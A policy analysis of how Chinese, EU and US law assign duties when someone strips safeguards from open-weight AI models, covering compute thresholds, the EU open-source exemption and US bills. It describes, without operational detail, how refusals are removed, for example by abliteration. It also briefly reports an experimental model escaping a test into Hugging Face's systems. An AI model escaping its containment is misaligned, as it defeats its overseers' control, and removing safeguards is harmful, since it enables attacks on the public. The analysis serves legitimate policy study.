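# How China, the European Union and the United States regulate the removal of safeguards from open-weight AI models

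## Open weights, safeguards and the three legal regimes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change it. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are well-known examples. With a closed-weight model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the company keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface.

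Many people call open-weight models "open source", which Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes as an imprecise shorthand. In software, open source means that the code is public and that a standard licence lets anyone reuse and alter it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), AI companies that publish weights often hold back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. *The ATOM Report* (2026) treats "open-weight" as the most precise term because it covers any downloadable weights, whatever the licence. The missing data and code make little difference to safeguards, because changing a model's behaviour requires neither. The licence can still matter in law. The EU, for example, exempts some models released under free and open-source licences from certain duties.

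### Two kinds of safeguard

Developers limit what a model will do in two ways. Built-in safeguards are refusals and other safe behaviour trained into the weights, so every copy starts out with them. Service-side safeguards are filters, monitoring and account checks that run around the model on the host's computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. A company that publishes a model and also runs a chat service can still filter the chat service, but a copy on somebody's laptop has only the built-in safeguards.

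Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards cheaply and with little expertise, and research on tamper-resistant models has not yet changed that. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. Legislators who assign duties to "the person who removed the safeguards" therefore have to account for people who don't know they did so.

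It also has to cover models that had few safeguards to begin with. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as released. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working cyberattack code, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. If a model already helps with a dangerous task when it is released, the modifier (anyone who changes released weights) has not restored that ability, and the case against the original developer looks quite different.

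### How common modified copies are

A modified copy is a model that a modifier has changed. Many are made for reasons unrelated to safety, such as adapting a model to a firm's own documents or to a language the developer neglected. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), by an AI security company, gives the most careful count of copies without safeguards. It covers uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 for every original. Most of the repackaged copies were smaller files that run on ordinary computers. Modifiers published roughly 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and roughly 338 a month afterwards, once free software had automated the work.

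Journalists' figures also show growth. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular technique, against about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by July more than 6,500 models had tags saying their safeguards had been removed. None of these numbers is exact. Tags depend on what uploaders choose to write. 10a Labs started from keyword searches and used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates, and its totals count pages on the site, not distinct sets of weights. Every method misses modified models whose makers don't disclose the change or never publish them. But the growth is too large for these problems to explain.

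Uploads are a poor guide to use because people run these models on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. The nearest thing to evidence of use comes from 10a Labs, which surveyed GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that build on or recommend models without safeguards. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud or similar ends, and the other 75% as ambiguous.

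Removing safeguards can serve legitimate purposes. Police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre told NPR, and the head of an AI security company said that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research. Refusals can also hinder defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reports, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A law that treats every removal of a safeguard as a wrong will cover some of this legitimate work.

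### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a missing safeguard matters depends on what the model can do without it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It estimated the gap by finding closed models that had scored about as well as a given open model.

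AISI ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as closed models from February 2026, which is the source of the four-month figure. In the other test, the model had to carry out a long attack on simulated company networks by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it rests on a small number of networks with no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

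Other estimates include those from CAISI and Epoch AI's running tracker *Open-weight models*. The table compares them.

| Tester | Date | Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
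| CAISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated lag depends a good deal on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short cyber tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind on a broader set of abilities. Still, every estimate falls between three and eight months, so the claim that open models are years behind would be hard to defend.

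A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve in jumps, as they did in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest closed models. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3's successor matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" while the ability available to everyone has risen. If that continues, in well under a year anyone will be able to download models with the abilities that closed developers now guard with service-side safeguards, and the downloaded models' own safeguards will be removable.

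### Who the law can address

Up to five parties can be involved between a model's training and its harmful use: the original developer, the modifier, the hosting site, the deployer and the end user. Each controls something different after release.

The original developer has nearly all of its control before publication, when it decides what to train in, what to take out and whether to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. AISI placed this model level with Claude Mythos 5, so a good deal of ability evidently remained. With gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025, OpenAI instead delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than models already available. Modifiers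 have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's approach seemingly sensible but complain that the company applied its own framework with no outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks without showing similar tests.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot recall or repair the copies, or see what anyone does with them. It still controls its own hosted service, the design of the next version and the licence. The licence is the weakest of these controls. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its model anyway. Özcan and colleagues give this as an example of how little developers can do to enforce such terms.

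A modifier decides what to change and whether to share the result. Once it shares a copy, other people have the file, so it is in much the same position as the original developer. One account in the 10a Labs data published 192 models without safeguards, and other accounts turned them into about 1,800 repackaged copies. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 modifiers, 61% of whom had published exactly one such model. A regulator would find it hard to pursue so many small publishers, many of them known only by a username.

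The hosting site can delete a model's page, restrict who may download it and set rules for uploaders. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals does not obviously fall under that rule. In early October 2026 the site removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models by the same maker, including another modified GLM-5.3, were still up in November, and the company did not explain the difference. Deletion has some effect because just three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted. But deleting a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies on other sites or on people's own disks.

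A deployer is a business or person that uses a model in a product, service or activity. Deployers can restore much of the control that is lost when a model's weights are published. They can filter requests, keep logs, cut off abusive customers and limit which files and programs the model can access, but they can also choose to do none of this. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned a modified version of a model by the French company Mistral and sells access to it as uncensored. It is therefore involved in both modification and deployment, and is much easier to find than a hobbyist.

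The end user controls the requests and what happens to the answers. Someone who downloads a modified copy and runs it at home does not need a deployer, and no one else can notice misuse. The same person may also have made the modifications. The five parties are roles, and one person can fill several of them, so a statute written for five separate companies will fit some cases badly.

### The three regimes

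These parties are often in different countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but Western models still account for 57% of the modified copies that 10a Labs found, and Chinese models for 38%. A model from Beijing can pass through an anonymous account and an American hosting site and end up in a product sold in Germany. Chinese, EU and US law might each apply to some part of that chain, and the three regimes start from different premises.

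China regulates AI services offered to the public, mainly through the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to open and closed models alike. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles filings for these services. Özcan and colleagues judged in July 2025 that the rules focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Rules for services clearly cover a company that runs a chatbot, but it is less clear whom they cover when a company uploads a model's weights.

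The European Union's AI Act regulates models and systems placed on the EU market. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable of these are classed as posing "systemic risk" and carry heavier duties. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises providers, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 helps them comply. Because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

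The United States has no general federal statute on the subject. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models in 2023, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That leaves state statutes, general law such as negligence and computer-crime rules, and voluntary federal testing. CAISI does much of that testing under agreements with developers, but it can test a model without one if the weights are public and it can download them. In 2026, the White House added a voluntary cyber-risk review for certain closed models. The review did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American and Chinese policymakers are also debating whether to restrict the release of open-weight models.

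Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write ransomware. A stranger removes the refusal and publishes the modified model, and somebody else uses it to attack a hospital. The developer can truthfully say that its own version would have refused, and the stranger can truthfully say that they only removed the refusal from a model that could already write ransomware. Who is responsible for behaviour that the original developer trained out and someone else restored?

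## Whether publishing weights makes a developer responsible

The original developer can be held responsible for a restored behaviour only if the law already gave it duties, and what triggers those duties differs by regime. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is making a model available on the market, which includes publishing its weights. Under China's Interim Measures, it is serving the public, which publishing weights probably does not do. California and New York base their duties on how much computing power went into training, so publishing weights has little bearing on whether they apply.

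### A free download counts in the EU

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 3, a provider is any person or body that builds such a model, or has someone else build it, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidance for model providers lists downloads as one way to do this, along with programming interfaces, cloud services and integration into an application. Companies outside the EU are also providers if their models reach the EU market, so a developer that posts weights where Europeans can download them can be a provider even if it has no office, customers or revenue in Europe.

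The words "commercial activity" leave some doubt about hobbyists and students. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service is acting commercially on any ordinary reading, but a student who uploads a thesis project probably isn't. Model size narrows the problem a little. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion parameters (another word for weights), which are small by current standards, typically need that much. The figure is a guide, so the Commission can treat a narrow model above it as not general-purpose, or a versatile model below it as general-purpose.

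The guidance does not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading, so a developer that relies on a different reading takes a risk.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from three of the basic duties. The table shows which ones and also lists the duties for models with systemic risk.

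| Duty | Ordinary provider | Exempt open-source provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
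| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must not charge for it. The model must not pose systemic risk. Many well-known "open" models could fail on the licence alone. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone use the model.

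Charging for related services complicates a developer's position. Recital 103 of the Act treats paid support and platform services tied to a model as possible forms of monetisation, although recitals only explain a law's purpose and impose no duties. A lab that gives away its weights and sells a hosted version would want to show that the free copy is fully usable without the paid one.

The copyright duties still apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on. Recital 104 gives essentially this reason.

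The exemption has little to do with safeguards, because none of the three duties it removes requires a developer to train refusals into a model or to check how easily a modifier could remove them. Closed-weight providers below the systemic-risk level have no such duty under these provisions either. The exemption could even discourage developers from prohibiting the removal of safeguards in their licences, since that term would restrict modification and might make the developer ineligible for the exemption. This effect is probably small, because developers can do little to enforce their licences.

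### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Publishing a model gives outsiders information about it, which is a fair substitute for some of the documentation, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. Recital 112 also supports involving the Commission early, because measures to bring a model into compliance may be harder to carry out after an open release.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models and so should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The extra duties apply until the Commission accepts that argument.

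The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power matters for open-weight models in particular because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of compute. A threshold based only on training compute will miss a model that is just as capable but was trained with less.

### China regulates the service

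Article 2 of China's 2023 Interim Measures covers the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but do not offer such services to that public, whatever the model's licence or size. The EU's AI Act also excludes pre-release research, but a developer can no longer use that exclusion once it has placed the model on the market. The Chinese measures, as written, still exclude a developer that publishes its research, as long as it does not offer these services to the public in mainland China.

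The measures do not mention weights or downloads. The strongest argument that uploading alone falls outside them is that an uploader couldn't perform many of the duties they impose. A provider must stop generating illegal content when it finds any, restrict or suspend users who break the law, and handle complaints. All of this requires a running service with users the provider can see. Someone who downloads weights gets a file that produces nothing until they run it on their own machine.

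A regulator could nevertheless try to treat a developer that offers weights for download as a provider, because Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer generative AI services through programming interfaces "and other means". Chinese regulators have tended to read their powers broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. It reports that the more demanding filing process generally covered public-facing products, but that officials sometimes seemed to include products meant only for businesses.

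China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", a term that largely overlaps with generative AI, create a further doubt because they apply both to service providers and to those who give them technical support. Both must register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. Bit Wise reports that Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as technical support for its business products. If a Chinese company builds a chatbot on someone else's open weights, the original developer has supplied the technology in an ordinary sense. But the comparison with Baidu is weak, because Baidu was selling a product to customers it knew, while a developer who uploads weights may never learn that the chatbot exists.

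Filing figures help only a little, because they do not show how many unfiled models had public weights. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed registration. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions may never have tried to file because they did not intend to put their models online. Building a model without filing therefore appears to have been normal.

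The Interim Measures most likely do not cover a lab that only uploads weights, though they apply to anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights in China. This gap rarely matters for the best-known Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all run public chatbots in China, so the CAC can regulate them as service providers however it treats their uploads.

### The United States has state laws and no general federal duty

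No federal statute imposes a general duty on a company simply for training an AI model or publishing its weights. The closest measure is President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which invites but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. According to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the order does not require licensing or testing and does not let the government veto a launch.

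California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does impose duties on any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". The statutory text, which CounselStack reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must make some public disclosure when it deploys a new model, and large ones must disclose considerably more.

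SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for use, modification or copying. That fairly describes publishing weights, so a developer above the threshold deploys a model when it uploads the weights, just as it does when it launches a chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same test as California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended act adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states as having enacted rules on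 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by October.

These thresholds are high, and two well-known open-weight models show how high. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are general-purpose models under the EU guidance. The Llama model is also well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the open-source exemption would not help Meta whatever its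 licence allowed. Neither is a frontier model in California, where the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek would have needed about 30 times as much compute to reach it, and Meta between two and three times as much. Developers have since trained larger models, but the developer of an open-weight model that falls between the two thresholds still has the EU's heaviest duties and none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

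The revenue test also tends to favour developers that give their models away, because they usually earn less than those that sell access. A well-funded start-up could spend billions on an open-weight model, earn $200 million a year and face only California's lighter duties.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Whether the state laws last depends on Congress. Federal statutes override conflicting state laws (preemption), but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited that vote when supporters of a moratorium tried to add one to a defence bill in November.

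President Trump called the same month for "one Federal Standard", and in December signed an order on a national policy framework for AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but did not overturn those laws. In March 2026 the White House released a "National Policy Framework", which recommended that Congress write a single national approach but changed no one's duties. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had drafted a bill to write the December order into law, while House Democrats introduced one to protect the states' power to legislate.

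The proposals since then have had support from both parties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but not those on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its safety provisions closely followed the California, New York and Illinois laws it would have displaced, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that preemption would need votes from both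 parties in any case.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is now before the House of Representatives. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial test. A "large" developer would be one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which would include well-funded start-ups with low sales.

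The bill also deals with weights more directly than the state laws do. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for modification or copying, as California's does. It gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided the change is significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. So a company that had sold a model through a chatbot and then published the weights would probably have to report on the model's risks again. That seems right, since publication removes every service-side safeguard at once.

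The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. States would keep their general law, such as negligence, and their rules for deployers and users. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed the bill still in committee in early September.

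Two later proposals differ on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text. In November, three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026, so the state laws stand.

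### Three laboratories

Three hypothetical labs illustrate the differences. The first only uploads weights, while the second also runs a public chatbot. The third, in China, uploads its weights to an American hosting site, and someone in Germany downloads them.

| Laboratory | EU | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads weights only | Provider, with lighter duties if it meets the open-source conditions | Probably outside the Interim Measures | Inside only above 10^26 operations |
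| Also runs a chatbot | Provider of the model, and of the chatbot if it offers that in the EU | Inside if the chatbot serves the public in China | Same threshold, and chatbot revenue counts towards the $500 million |
| Chinese lab, US site, German download | Provider despite its location | The download abroad is outside, but a chatbot at home is inside | Same threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts |

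Running a chatbot makes the greatest difference in China, where it moves the developer from probably outside the rules to clearly inside them. In the EU, the developer is already a provider, but running a chatbot adds duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and charging for access could put the open-source exemption at risk. In California, the chatbot matters mainly because of the revenue it brings in.

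Under the Commission's reading, the German download makes the Chinese lab a provider, even though the hosting site is in the United States. If the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold and has a free licence, the lab has to publish a training summary and have a copyright policy, but it does not have to appoint a representative in Europe. The Interim Measures do not apply to a download in Germany, because the person downloading is not part of the public in mainland China. If training took less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply either. The lab could therefore release a capable model with no duties under these laws beyond the training summary and the copyright policy, neither of which concerns whether the model will help someone write ransomware.

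If the lab trains a larger model, using more than 10^25 FLOP, EU law requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks and appoint an EU representative. Above 10^26 FLOP, it also meets California's definition of a frontier developer, and if it belongs to a group like Alibaba, its affiliates' revenue would easily make it a large frontier developer. It is unclear whether California could enforce its law against a company in Hangzhou.

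A developer may also use its licence to try to stay out of the EU market. Tencent has published several of its Hunyuan models under terms that exclude the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the provider's role. The legal duties then fall on a company that had no part in training the model and may know little about its safeguards. Europeans can usually still download the files despite the exclusion.

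### For and against exempting open releases

Supporters of the EU exemption argue that open models help research and innovation and are transparent by nature. A university group that publishes a small model earns nothing from it, and may keep the weights to itself if publishing means hiring a European representative. The duties it is spared would also achieve less than they do for a closed model, because outsiders can test the weights themselves. American legislators make a similar case for sparing small developers, though they base the exemption on size. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying the rules to large investments leaves smaller firms free to build new technology.

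One objection to the exemption is that a licence is a poor measure of danger. Two identical models carry the same risk even if one has a free licence and the other a restrictive one. Another is that an open-weight developer cannot recall its copies, which is a reason to demand more of it before it publishes. Publishing the weights also doesn't give a small company a record of which tests the developer ran, or of whether ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken the model's refusals. The company could run its own tests, but the developer could answer both questions in a page.

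The exemption from providing documentation is easier to defend than the exemption from appointing a representative. Independent testers can make up for some missing documentation, but only the developer can appoint someone to answer to the AI Office on its behalf, and most of the capable open-weight models now come from companies outside the EU. Requiring a representative only from companies above a certain revenue would spare the university group and still give the AI Office a contact for the larger companies.

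For models that could do serious harm, the thresholds matter more than the exemption. The EU's exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. China and the American states have no licence-based exemption, but the states' high compute threshold has much the same effect for any open-weight model below it. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time, because it would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

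## When a modified copy counts as a new model

A developer's duties under these laws cover the model it released. They may not cover a copy that someone else has modified, and the modifier may acquire duties too. The EU decides this mainly by how much computing power the modification used, China by who offers the modified model to the public, and California by whether the modifier did enough training to count as a frontier developer. None of these tests depends directly on whether the modifier removed safeguards.

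### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, including how large the change must be. Recital 97 recognises that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models (train them further, usually on a much smaller set of data) "into new models". Recital 109 limits that person's duties as a provider to the modification.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), describe two possible readings of the Act. In the first, it places no duties on fine-tuners, because its rule on modification, Article 25, covers only high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. In the second, which they think much more likely, some fine-tuners become providers. Otherwise, they point out, an organisation could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan and nobody would have any safety duties for the result.

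The Commission also treats some modifiers as providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

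modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because training a large model on new data takes more computing power than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones.

If a modifier does not know how much computing power the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one that does not.

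Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a modifier removes its refusals with a run of 10^20 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or about 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 167,000 times the size of the modifier's run. At 40% of its peak speed, one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, could complete the modifier's run in about three days but would take about 1,300 years to reach the threshold.

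The table applies the rule to the same run on other models.

| Original model | Threshold (FLOP) | Factor by which a run of 10^20 falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.67 × 10^25 | 167,000 |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11,000 |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 330 |

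If modifiers cannot find out that the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the fallback figure gives them a threshold one-fifth as high as if they knew. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore lowers the amount of compute at which its modifiers take on duties. The run is still far below the threshold in every row of the table.

Much larger modifications also fall short of the threshold. To reach it, a modifier of the largest Llama 3.1 model would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. Large gains in ability can require far less training than that. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning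 typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The one-third threshold is therefore a weak indicator of changed capabilities, even leaving safeguards aside.

Some ways of removing safeguards involve no training in the ordinary sense. In a popular technique called abliteration, the modifier runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. This takes very little computing power, and so does compressing a model to fit on a laptop. Neither the people who abliterate models nor those who repackage the modified copies come near the threshold.

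Merging is harder to classify because the guidelines do not specify how to count the computing power of a merge made by a modifier. Averaging two models' weights takes almost no computation, but the guidelines tell developers estimating a model's total to include the computing power used to train the models that were merged. If the same rule applies to modifiers, someone could merge two large models at home and pass the one-third threshold without training anything.

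### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and public training summary have to cover only the data the modifier added. A modifier outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the modified model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the modifier should not need the documentation or the representative.

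If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. Few hobbyists could do all this, and a modifier who published a model because it no longer refused anything would also struggle to explain how they were reducing its risks.

The threshold applies only to those who modify a model independently of its original developer. When the developer trains its own model further, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model regardless of how much computing power the training uses. A developer that published a less restricted version of its own systemic-risk model would therefore have to cover that version in its existing risk assessment.

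These rules appear not to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission's download page for the guidelines lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, dates guidelines on the same subject to both April and July 2026. Those dates are probably mistakes, because the contents it describes match the 2025 text. The update's summary of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, mentions no change to the rules for those who modify models.

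LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported in February 2026 that the Commission planned to review the Act's compute thresholds that year. If the Commission raised the 10^25 figure, the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models would rise too.

### Whether removing safeguards is a significant change anyway

Since the one-third mark is only indicative, a modifier who stays below it could still become a provider by changing the model significantly in some other way. The argument that removing safeguards does this has five steps:

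1. A significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk makes the modifier a provider, and any one of them is enough.
2. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security. The risk therefore depends on what people can get the model to do, as well as on what it is able to do.
3. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon is less likely to cause that harm if it refuses to help.
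4. Removing the refusals and publishing the result makes the harm significantly more likely.
5. The modifier is therefore the provider of a new model with systemic risk.

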